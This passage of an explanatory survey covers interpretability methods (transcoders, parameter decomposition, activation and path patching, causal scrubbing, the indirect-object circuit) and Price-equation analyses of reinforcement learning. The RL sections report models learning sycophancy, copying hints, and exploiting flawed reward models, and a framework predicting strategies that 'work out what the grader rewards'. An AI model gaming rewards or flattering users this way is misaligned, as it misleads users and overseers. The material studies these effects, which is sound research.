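to each of the first three outputs, and that no other feature is active nearby. For the inputs (1, 1, 1), it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct, so an error node would be zero. If we lower the first input to 0.8, the correct answer is (0.8, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). An attribution graph for the repeated example would contain edges from every input to every output, and the real network has no such connections.

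As a possible remedy, Olah added a penalty for any difference between the transcoder's gradients and the network's. This essentially eliminated the memorizing feature but left some other features slightly distorted. Olah describes the results as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real network, where one neuron often serves several features, which blurs the gradients. The toy example still shows that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs while computing them differently. The perturbation experiments are better evidence of how often this happens in language models.

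### Splitting the weights

A transcoder approximates the network's computation using different weights, while parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights into components that sum to the originals.

Weights, like outputs, can be decomposed in infinitely many ways. For example, a tiny network that computes 2·x1 + 3·x2 has weights (2, 3). In this example, only one input is ever on at a time. The table shows how many components we must keep so that removing any combination of the others leaves the output unchanged.

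| Split of (2, 3) | Needed when x1 = 1 | Needed when x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) + (0, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 5) + (1, −2) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 0) + (0, 3) + (5, 0) + (−5, 0) | 3 | 1 |

All three splits are exact. In the first, each input uses its own component, and removing the other changes nothing. In the second, both components are necessary for both inputs. The third contains two components that cancel. When x1 is on, removing both leaves the output at 2, but removing only one changes it to −3 or 7.

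Requiring the output to be preserved under these removals singles out the first split, whereas requiring the components to sum to the original weights does not. The removal requirement is also an empirical constraint, because the result depends on what the network does with the inputs it receives. If x1 and x2 were always on together, the first split would need both components every time, and a single component with the undivided weights (2, 3) would work equally well.

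Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned these ideas into attribution-based parameter decomposition, which trains the components on three objectives:

- Faithfulness: the components should sum to the original weights.
- Minimality: for each input, the few components with the largest attributions should reproduce the network's output without the rest.
- Simplicity: each component should involve as few layers and as few independent directions as possible.

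The first objective resembles completeness, and a network split neuron by neuron would satisfy it perfectly. The second depends on gradient attributions to choose which components to keep and on a number k that sets how many. Braun and colleagues sometimes also trained the components to reproduce the network's intermediate activations, because the method might otherwise find a different computation with the same output, as Olah's transcoder did.

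Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the attributions with random removals. They split each weight matrix into pieces of rank one, which means that a piece responds to a single direction in its input and writes in a single direction. For each piece, a small trained network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. During training, they multiply the piece by

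m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while a piece with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. The output has to stay close to the original's whatever the random numbers are, so pieces that merely cancel each other can't pass as unimportant.

The method has four objectives. The pieces should sum to the weights, the output should stay about the same when pieces are randomly removed from all layers at once, it should also stay about the same when they are removed from one layer at a time, and the importances should be small. Without the last objective, the method could give every piece an importance of 1 and never remove anything.

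### Toy networks with known parts

Both groups began with small networks for which they thought they knew the right answer. In one, five inputs pass through a bottleneck with two dimensions, and there should be one component for each input. The attribution-based method found components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity of 0.998) but were about 11% too short. The random-removal method got the directions right to three decimal places and the lengths to within 1%.

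A harder network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron must contribute to several. Braun and colleagues obtained one component per function and then removed half of the components at random. The output changed little when the components for the active inputs were kept, and much more when they were removed. Some components were also partly responsible for a second function, and removing them disrupted the output more when that function was in use.

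The two methods disagree about this network's output weights. The attribution-based method divided them into about 100 components, one per function. The method based on random removals gave 50 rank-one pieces that were nearly always needed together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single component. Both sets of components approximately sum to the same matrix, so checking the sum can't show which decomposition is right. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of k. When they made the penalty on importance too strong, their own method also produced roughly one piece per function, but the removals then changed the output more. This is good evidence for the single component, though they admit they weren't sure of the right answer beforehand.

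### From toy networks to a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They removed supposedly unimportant pieces both at random and adversarially, by searching for the combination whose removal does the most damage.

They also added a remainder for each weight matrix, equal to the original matrix minus the sum of its pieces. Like an error node, the remainder makes the sum exact for any set of pieces. But an error node stays in the graph and supplies whatever the features lack, while the remainder has an importance of zero by definition, so the training objectives require the model to work without it.

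The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 had any importance at a given token. The table shows the model's loss when predicting text (lower is better) with different sets of pieces and no remainder. The last column gives the percentage of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
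| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, others reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Adding the remainder to all the pieces would bring the loss back to exactly 2.71 even if the pieces were random. The rows with removals are more informative because they show that the important pieces preserve much of the model's behavior, but far from all of it.

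Adversarial removals did more damage. After 20 steps of searching, the predictions diverged from the original model's by 0.83 on a standard measure, and after 160 steps by 25. Setting all of the model's weight matrices to zero gives 67. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider complete robustness desirable, so it is hard to say what result would be good enough. But the decomposition clearly doesn't meet the stricter requirement that the output hold up under every combination of removals.

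With each method's usual training, parameter decomposition gave better predictions than transcoders for the same number of active parts. This clear lead disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objectives, although parameter decomposition still did better on objectives other than the one used in its training.

Its pieces also depended less on the size of the decomposition. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. The number of features the transcoders used grew roughly in proportion to the number available, because the transcoders kept splitting broad features into narrower ones. A stable count suggests that the pieces reflect something about the network, but it doesn't prove that they are the right ones.

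The method also splits attention weights, so it can address the step that attribution graphs freeze. One piece in the second layer seemed to make several heads attend to recent tokens, which a unit confined to a single head could not have captured. Removing this piece greatly reduced attention to those tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other pieces of the same matrix had no discernible effect.

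The main obstacle to using the method on larger models is the amount of computation it needs. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore look only for the components that process chosen inputs, such as one prompt or one kind of code, and leave everything else to a single large catch-all component. They report recovering reproducible circuits this way in toy networks and small language models. The catch-all is another remainder, and a very large one, so the evidence has to come from how well the small components work on the chosen inputs.

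The authors' forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. A commenter doubted this kind of approach because transformers don't seem very sparse, meaning that they may use too many of their parts at once for any short list to suffice. The 205 pieces per token look sparse, at only about 2% of those in use, but keeping only those pieces sets the model back to where it was after 12% of its training. Either a better split exists or the model depends on many small contributions from the other pieces, and these results don't show which.

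## The Price equation applied to reinforcement learning of language models

The neural-network decompositions described so far decompose a trained model. The Price equation splits a change over time, so researchers can apply it to training, which changes how often a model behaves in a certain way.

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and a program or a second model gives every answer a score called the reward. An update adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the cycle repeats with new answers. GRPO, a common version of the method, compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

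Even if the reward depends only on whether the answer to a math problem is correct, training can also make the answers longer or more flattering. The Price equation is a way to track such side effects.

### Answers as a population

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's possible answers as the population. An answer's frequency is its probability p, which an update changes to p′. The ratio

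ω = p′/p

takes the place of relative fitness. Its average over the old model's answers is 1, provided that the update gives no probability to answers that were impossible before. Let s be an answer's score for some trait, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The same algebra as in biology then gives

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + Exp(ω·d)

where d is the change in an answer's own trait score. Whether a text agrees with the user doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it, so here d is zero and only the selection term remains.

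In the following example, an update makes correct answers more probable and pays no attention to whether they agree with the user.

| Answer | Old probability | New probability | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.2 |
| Correct, disagrees | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Wrong, agrees | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, disagrees | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.8 |

Agreement rises from 0.60 to 0.64 because the old model agreed with the user in 80% of its correct answers and only 40% of its wrong ones. The covariance is

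(0.40·1.2 + 0.20·0.8) − 0.60 = 0.04

The bracket is simply the new probability of agreeing, so here too the calculation requires the new average.

A different update could have rewarded agreement itself, multiplying the probability of every agreeing answer by 16/15 and that of every other answer by 0.9. Agreement would again rise from 0.60 to 0.64, and the covariance would again be 0.04. In Sober's terms, the equation records selection of agreement but does not show whether there was selection for it.

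Soubki and colleagues use the term trait hitchhiking for selection of a trait that the reward doesn't target. One of their examples is the silver fox. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Their other example, the long tail of the male widowbird, fits less well. They write that long tails don't cause reproductive success, but in the experiment they cite, males with artificially lengthened tails had more mating success.

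Biologists and computer scientists had already linked the Price equation to learning algorithms. Soubki and colleagues cite Altenberg, who applied it in 1995 to genetic algorithms, programs that breed solutions to a problem, and a 2025 paper in which Frank uses it to write many learning algorithms in a common form. That form shows what the algorithms share but doesn't predict what a particular model will learn from any of them.

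### Reconstructing a change after the update

To estimate the covariance for a real language model, Soubki and colleagues save a copy of the model before and after each update. They sample answers from the old copy and score them for the trait. Then they run both copies on these answers to find each answer's old and new probabilities. They compare the resulting covariance with a direct measurement, which is the average trait score in fresh answers from the new copy minus the average in fresh answers from the old one.

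Both procedures estimate the same quantity for any reward and any update. If they agree, the samples were large enough and the code calculated the probabilities correctly, but their agreement is not evidence about why the trait changed.

The check can still fail. Suppose an update raises one answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.1. A sample of 1,024 answers drawn before the update has about a 10% chance of including that answer, so the estimated covariance will usually miss the change. In a toy model small enough to calculate exactly, the final estimate was off by at most 0.005 with 64 or more samples per update, and by as much as 0.024 with fewer.

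A trait can also be internal to the network, such as the strength of an activation pattern while the model processes an answer. The same text may produce a different activation after an update, so the transmission term need not be zero. The network might even come to represent the same concept by a different pattern, and the strength of the old pattern would then no longer measure that concept.

Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem by training only the later layers of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and measuring the trait at an earlier, frozen layer. The traits were features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that, like the transcoders in the previous section, expresses activations as a sum of a few learned features. They trained the model on grade-school math problems for 20 updates, rewarding correct answers. Across three runs, the estimated and measured changes at each update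 had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02.

That close match is again a check on the accounting. The choice of features also allowed a rough prediction. Before training, the researchers picked five features that were more active in correct answers, five that were more active in wrong ones, and five that had almost no correlation with correctness. During training, the first five generally became more active and the next five less active, while the last five stayed close to their starting levels overall. The prediction could have failed, because the initial correlations came only from the old model's answers. But most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, after which the features leveled off while the model kept improving at math.

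### Hints that are sometimes right

The stronger causal evidence comes from experiments in which Soubki and colleagues changed the training conditions. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each prompt included a hint such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the model chose the correct answer.

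The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and control runs had no hints. Each of these six conditions had three runs of 100 updates. Matching runs used the same arithmetic questions in the same order, so their training material differed only in the hints.

The model's reliance on hints was measured on 512 new questions. The model answered each question twice, first with one wrong hint and then with a different wrong hint. The measure is how often it chose the first hint's answer when given that hint, minus how often it chose the same answer when given the second hint. The result is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them. This is better than counting matches, because a model that guesses badly would sometimes match a wrong hint by chance.

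| Hint accuracy in training | Runs that ended up copying almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hint | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Copying took over in five of the nine runs with hints that were right at least half the time, and in none of the other nine. If the hints' accuracy made no difference and the runs were independent, the probability of a split this lopsided in this direction would be about 1.5%. The experiment is too small to show where the threshold lies or why copying didn't take over in some runs. In the control runs, the model correctly answered 99% of the questions that came without a hint, which confirms that it could learn the arithmetic.

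In every condition, the average Price estimate of the total change in copying came within 0.016 of the measured change. The estimate was equally accurate whether or not copying took over in a run. Comparing the conditions shows that accurate hints cause copying, and the equation adds nothing to that conclusion.

Copying is probably not a hitchhiker in the way floppy ears are. When the hints are right 90% of the time, a model that copies them earns the reward 90% of the time, so copying is a way of getting the reward even though it isn't part of the reward function.

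The toy model, a cleaner case, has 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, and every answer has a hidden quality that alone determines its chance of earning a reward. Soubki and colleagues gave some of the answers a trait and varied its correlation with quality without changing the rewards. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Giving an answer the trait without changing its quality would not affect its reward, so the trait spreads only because it is correlated with quality.

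This result shows, unsurprisingly, that a bystander trait can spread. The toy model stores a separate number for each possible answer, and training raises the numbers of well-rewarded answers. In a language model, however, answers share the same weights, so reinforcing one answer can change the probability of many others.

### Putting the reward in place of the ratio

Researchers can't use ω in a forecast, because computing it requires the updated model. They need a substitute they can measure beforehand, and the obvious candidate is the reward.

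Suppose an update multiplies each answer's probability by e^(η·A), where A is its advantage and η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. To a first approximation, ω = 1 + η·(A − Ā), where Ā is the average advantage. Substituting this into the selection term gives

change in average trait ≈ η·Cov(A, s)

In the example with four kinds of answers, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and is used directly as the advantage. Its covariance with agreement is 0.40 − 0.5·0.6 = 0.10. With a step size of 0.4, the forecast rise in agreement is 0.04.

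This substitution turns an identity into a claim that can be false, as does the step from the Price equation to the breeder's equation. The hint experiment shows one way the claim can fail. Every hint on the evaluation questions was wrong, so copying the hint would never have earned a reward. A forecast based on the rewards for those questions would have predicted less copying. Copying increased because the model had learned it from training questions on which it was rewarded.

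The chain rule gives a more general formula, which allows for such spillovers. If the update is a very small step along the gradient, then

change in average trait ≈ η · sum over training answers of A·k

where k is the rate at which the average trait changes as an update reinforces that answer. In the hint experiment, k would be positive for a correct answer that the model had copied from a hint, because reinforcing it also makes the model more likely to copy wrong hints. Researchers could calculate every term before the update, from the old model and its training answers, although k requires gradients and is more expensive than a covariance.

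A and k change over a longer stretch of training. Summing the effects of ever smaller steps along the actual path would give the exact total, as in integrated gradients. But nobody knows the path until training has finished, so this decomposition would again only record what happened.

### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

Many developers train chatbots with a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Reward models tend to overrate long answers with many headers and lists, so chatbots learn to write them. Developers can edit the reward model to correct this, but they normally have to train the chatbot again to find out whether the edit worked.

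Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, try to predict the outcome first. They take a partly trained chatbot and continue its training with either the old reward model or an edited one. Since both branches start from the same chatbot, the forecast for the difference between them is

difference in trait ≈ κ · average over prompts of Cov(s, new score − old score)

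where κ is a coefficient that reflects how far training moves the chatbot. To calculate the covariance, they sample 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from the starting chatbot and score them with both reward models. No training is necessary.

They compared this forecast with a rival that looks more causal. To measure the effect of a feature such as headers, they deleted all the headers from an answer, left every other character unchanged, and recorded how far the reward model's score fell. The rival forecast combines the changes in these effects with the covariances among the features. The two forecasts agree if the edit changes the score by a fixed amount per unit of each measured feature.

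The scores are not additive in this way. Deleting only the headers and bold type lowered the original reward model's score by 0.174 standard deviations on average, and deleting only the list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum of the separate effects. The two kinds of formatting partly substitute for each other, like the two switches that can each sound the alarm.

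For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues made eight edited reward models. Each raised or lowered the reward for headers and bold type, for list markers, and for closing summaries, and either raised the reward for lists of outside resources or left it unchanged. They retrained the edited models and an unedited placebo on the same pairs of texts, changing only how strongly each pair's label favored one text over the other. They then trained chatbots from six starting points with each of the nine reward models, for 54 runs of 200 steps each. They fixed all the forecasts and the plan for analyzing them before the first run.

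The table compares the two forecasts near the end of training. A direction counts as stable if the forecast had the same sign at all six starting points. The percentages are reductions in squared error compared with a forecast of no change.

| | Covariance forecast | Price forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Stable directions correct | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Change explained, three main features | 82% | 50% |
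| Headers and bold type only | 71% | 87% |
| List markers only | 91% | 66% |
| Length only | 84% | 7% |

Both forecasts got every stable direction right, and almost all of the difference between them comes from length. A reward model that gives more reward for headers may also give higher scores to the long answers that contain them. Length can't be deleted cleanly, so this scheme assigns it no value, and the rival forecast misses this effect. If length is left out and each feature has its own coefficient, the two forecasts do about equally well.

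The price measures the effect of changing one feature while leaving the rest of the answer alone. An association was more useful than this causal effect for predicting how training would change the chatbot, because an update reinforces everything an answer contains. Wang and colleagues intervened on the reward models and observed what the chatbots learned, so the experiment does support a causal claim about training. But the covariance forecast doesn't show which features the reward model responds to.

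### How much of the forecast came first

The 82% figure is only partly a forecast, because Wang and colleagues fixed the covariances in advance but fitted κ to the results, with one value for each of the three main features. The fitting had little effect on the conclusion, since the three values were similar (41, 47 and 49) and a single common value also explained 82%.

Wang and colleagues also left two of the eight edits out of the main analysis. Both raised the price of closing summaries and lowered that of headers, and the answers grew so long that 48% and 30% of them hit the length limit, compared with 2% to 3% under the placebo. The original plan called for excluding such runs. With all eight edits included, the covariance forecast explains 83% of the change and the price forecast only 15%, so the exclusion didn't make their preferred method look better.

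Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter test with three real replacements for the reward model, two from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, and three starting points. This time they took κ from the earlier runs and changed nothing afterward. The covariance forecast got all seven stable directions right and explained 66% of the change after 200 steps. It was much less accurate on some details. With the Llama reward model, for example, the chatbot added about three and a half times as many headers as predicted, although the predicted increase was small.

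The main runs used a method that subtracts the other answers' average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO and three starting points, they got all 22 stable directions right and explained 75% of the change, while the Price forecast explained 55%.

Training included a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from a reference version of the chatbot. In theory, if training continued until the penalty balanced the reward, κ would equal 1/β, which was 200 in the main runs. Earlier in training, κ should depend on the step size and the number of steps, not on β. The fitted values of κ were 41 to 49, far below 200.

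To test this further, they trained chatbots with a penalty β of 0.0025, 0.005 or 0.01 and a reward model that valued formatting more. Formatting increased at a similar rate in all three cases, by 0.12 to 0.15 elements per answer per step. It eventually leveled off at 7.4 extra elements with the weakest penalty and 3.9 with the strongest. Full balance would require the second number to be a quarter of the first. Under a pure step-size account, formatting would not level off, so neither simple theory is right over the whole run.

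### A ranking that reversed

Besides knowing whether a chatbot will use fewer headers, developers want to know whether its answers will get better or only score higher under a flawed reward model. Wang and colleagues define "rent" as the original reward model's score for an answer minus the average score from two stronger judges. Each answer has its own rent, so rent can serve as the trait s in the same formula.

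The forecast's ranking of the six edits by their effect on rent had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking at steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. One edit, which lowered the price of headers and raised the price of list markers, had the largest predicted fall in rent and the largest actual fall at steps 20 to 30, but the largest rise by the end. A short trial run would have misled a developer as badly as the forecast did.

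The ranking also reversed in a replication that gave all the reward models the same spread of scores, and again under GRPO. It didn't reverse for the three real replacements, none of which lowered the reward for headers.

The initial covariance describes the chatbot's initial answers, which change during training. In another set of runs, Wang and colleagues reduced the penalty on formatting and recalculated the covariance after 400 steps. With a strong penalty, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled. With a weaker penalty, it had changed sign, so the same edited reward model now encouraged formatting relative to the placebo. They made these calculations after seeing the results, and the calculations don't fully explain the reversal. But they show that the covariance used for the forecast isn't constant, much like the coefficients in Hamilton's rule.

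One prediction about the start of training also failed. Wang and colleagues raised and lowered the penalty for formatting by equal amounts and calculated how fast the chatbot should respond to each change. The ratio of its response speed after the cut to its response speed after the increase was only about half what they predicted. They say that their theory doesn't explain this.

None of these failures would affect a Price calculation done after the fact. Soubki and colleagues' method could still calculate the change in rent at each update from the old and new probabilities, up to sampling error, before and after the ranking reversed.

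### Letting the trait's frequency change

A forecast over many steps needs a rule for how the covariance itself changes. For a yes-or-no trait, part of that rule follows from algebra. If a fraction π of answers has the trait, and these answers have an average advantage that is g higher than the others', then

Cov(A, s) = π·(1 − π)·g

The covariance is small when the trait is rare and grows as the trait spreads. If g stays constant, the trait's log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), rise by about η·g at each step.

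Suppose a trait starts in 1% of answers and η·g adds up to 5 over a training run. A forecast that keeps the covariance at its starting value predicts a rise to about 6%. If the covariance instead grows as the trait spreads, the forecast is 60%. A trait with the same advantage that starts in 0.01% of answers would reach only 1.5%.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a forecast of this type, inspired by population genetics. Before reinforcement learning starts, the developers use a few dozen groups of scored answers to measure how common a behavior is and how much higher its rewards are than those of the alternatives. They fit one more coefficient to a completed training run. With that coefficient unchanged, the equation predicted whether a misbehavior would spread or die out under different reward functions.

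Those predictions could have been wrong, and they concern a change that developers can make. Before this training began, a behavior's frequency helped predict its later frequency, but training could change that frequency dramatically. The equation still depends on g staying roughly constant, which is a reason for caution because the incentive in Wang and colleagues' runs sometimes doubled or changed sign as the chatbot changed.

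### Pressures across many environments

Researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have proposed a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a quantitative description of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to find which pressures favor misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause and not just penalize the behavior.

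The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied tasks should favor strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever the task.

Training in more environments plausibly favors general strategies over tricks that work in only one. Suppose a model gets 1,000 updates, divided equally among 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn a reward in 100 updates, while a strategy that works everywhere can earn one in all 1,000. With 100 environments, the trick can earn a reward in only 10 updates, while the general strategy still can in all 1,000. This comparison assumes that what a model learns in one environment carries over to the others, which needs to be tested empirically.

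Apollo Research reports verifying the framework in experiments across several training setups. Whether those results support a causal account depends on what the experiments compared. Showing that a measured change matches terms calculated from the updated model would be another check on the accounting. To test the prediction about the variety of environments, researchers would train copies of the same model on different numbers of environments, keep the amount of training fixed, and compare how often each copy seeks reward on tasks it has never seen.

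## Which tests would establish a mechanism

Researchers have to train several copies of a model to test a claim about training. They can test a claim about how a finished network works more quickly, by changing some activations partway through a computation and letting it continue.

To explain why a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", someone might propose that one head detects that "John" has appeared twice, and that its output makes another head attend to "Mary" and copy it. Direct logit attribution might show that the copying head adds 3 to the logit for "Mary", but it doesn't test the rest of this account.

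If removing the detecting head changes the answer, that head affects the answer, but it might not do so through the copying head. Researchers should therefore also alter the detecting head's output and check that the copying head's attention shifts. Prompts with new names and sentence forms test whether the account holds beyond the prompts that suggested it. Researchers should record the expected result before each experiment so that they can't adjust the account to fit. Rival accounts, such as a random set of heads of the same size, should fail the same tests, because tests that they also pass can't be used to separate a good explanation from a bad one.

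### What to put in a component's place

When researchers ablate a component, they have to replace its output with some value, because later components still take input from it. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resampling uses its output on a different prompt.

Suppose a component writes 6 for English prompts and 4 for French ones, and both languages are equally common. A later component outputs the distance between this value and 5.

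| Value supplied | Output |
|---|---|
| Original (4 or 6) | 1 |
| Zero | 5 |
| Mean (5) | 0 |
| From another prompt (4 or 6) | 1 |

Resampling correctly shows that the prompt's language makes no difference to this output. The other two methods change the output, but only because they supply values that never occur in normal use. Someone who saw only those results might conclude that the network was using the language.

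Resampling replaces a component's value with its value from another prompt, so it removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. If the answer to both is "Mary", a head that copies the answer will seem to do nothing. When researchers replace many components with values from different prompts, the resulting combination may never occur when the model runs normally.

Researchers usually apply these replacements to test a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that they think is responsible for some behavior. They replace everything outside the circuit and check whether it still behaves like the whole model. A common score is

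faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

where m is usually a difference between two logits, and m(nothing) is its value with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the model.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measured how far this score was from 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes. It used sentences like the one about Mary and John to test a fast method for ranking GPT-2's connections. The average distance was 0.03 when the method used activations from a matched prompt with a different answer, 0.29 when it used mean activations, and 0.75 for a random ranking. The benchmark also used matched prompts to evaluate the circuits, which probably favored the version of the method that used them.

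### Patching activations and paths

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one component's activation.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

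If copying a component's activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a run on a prompt about the Colosseum changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the component's output can determine which city the model names. The result may depend on the direction of the patch. Suppose either of two heads can produce "Paris" alone. Copying one head's activation into the Colosseum run then gives "Paris", but replacing that head's activation in the Eiffel Tower run with its activation from the Colosseum run changes nothing, because the other head still produces "Paris".

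A component can also affect the output by several routes. To separate these routes, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They run the model on an original sentence and an altered one, and choose a sending head and a receiver, which can be another head or the logits. Then they rerun the original sentence, but give the receiver the sender's output from the altered sentence. The other heads between the sender and the receiver keep their original outputs, and everything after the receiver responds normally.

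In the three-head example, where B cancels A's contribution of 3 to a logit, suppose A writes 0 on the altered sentence. Patching only the path from A to the logit changes the logit by −3, which is A's direct effect. Patching only the path from A to B changes the logit by +3, because B no longer subtracts anything. The second result shows that B's output depends on A's, which the list of attributions did not show.

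### Checking the steps of an algorithm

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a whole hypothesis at once. The hypothesis must specify which parts of the network matter and what information each part carries. Researchers then replace activations with others that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right.

Researchers can test a hypothesis about a mechanism by replacing each part's activation with its activation on another prompt. If a part supposedly doesn't matter, the replacement can come from any prompt. If it supposedly carries only the position of the repeated name, the replacement must come from a prompt with the repeated name in the same position. Researchers apply the same rule to that part's inputs and continue backward to the start of the network. If the model's performance falls, the hypothesis has left out something that matters.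 Even if performance holds up, the hypothesis may be wrong, because the effects of two omissions can cancel.

In an interchange intervention, researchers instead change a step and predict a new answer. The method comes from causal abstraction, a theory developed by Atticus Geiger and others that specifies when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory partly as a safeguard against "just-so" stories about models.

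Mueller and colleagues use addition to explain the method. They hypothesize that a model adds two-digit numbers by working out whether to carry a 1, which it should do for 17 + 25 but not for 30 + 47. If we run this algorithm on 17 + 25 but take the carry from 30 + 47, it returns 32. So researchers copy the activations that supposedly represent the carry from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25, and check whether the model also answers 32. This prediction is demanding because 32 is the wrong answer to both questions. The interchange accuracy is the percentage of such predictions that are correct.

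A variable such as the carry in addition may involve many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of the activation vector, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates between two runs of the model, and rotates the result back. Because training adjusts the rotation so that the swaps change the output as predicted, a fair test needs examples that were not used in training.

With this method, the carry hypothesis did poorly. Accuracy in the best layer was 65% for Llama 3.1 8B and 35% for Gemma 2 2B, which Mueller and colleagues consider no better than chance. The models may not use a carry, or they may represent it in a way that a rotation can't isolate. Results were much better for the hypothesis that a model answers a multiple-choice question by finding the position of the correct option and then retrieving its letter. Interchange accuracy for the position was 91% to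 100% in each of three models' best layers. Picking the best layer makes these numbers somewhat optimistic, but the contrast shows that the test can reject a plausible algorithm.

The benchmark also compared ways of dividing up activations. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than individual coordinates for locating the variables, and distributed alignment search did best.

### The indirect-object circuit

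The sentence about Mary and John comes from the best-known case study of a circuit, by Wang and colleagues. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

"Interpretability in the Wild" works backward from the output with path patching, using altered sentences with three unrelated names. It concludes that 26 heads are responsible for most of the model's behavior on the task. These heads mainly detect the repeated name, turn attention away from it, and copy the other name.

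| Heads | Claimed job | Test of that job |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | Signal where the repeated name first appeared | Changing the position in their output had at least 88% of the effect of changing the next group's output, and changing only the names had less than 8% |
| S-inhibition heads | Use this signal to keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name | Patching their path to the name movers shifted attention back to the repeated name |
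| Name movers | Copy the name they attend to | In a simulation where each head attended fully to one name, that name was among its top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head |

These tests examine intermediate steps, so they provide much more information than the heads' contributions to the final logits. Other heads complicate the account. Two "negative name movers" lower the correct name's logit. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the ordinary name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight backup heads took over the copying, a case of self-repair.

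With all other heads mean-ablated, the circuit retained 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's value. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit looks better, even though it omits heads that affect the model's answers.

Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. If a model contains two circuits that can each do the task, either one is faithful, because it reproduces the model's behavior on its own. But removing all of one circuit's heads in this way destroys that circuit and leaves the full model working, which shows that the circuit was an incomplete explanation.

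The smaller circuit failed the tests that removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads, while the larger one passed. But a search for the most damaging sets to remove found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the larger circuit's logit difference and the model's, almost as large as the original logit difference of 3.56. The smaller circuit did about as badly on this test. The results therefore favored the larger circuit but also showed that it was still missing something important.

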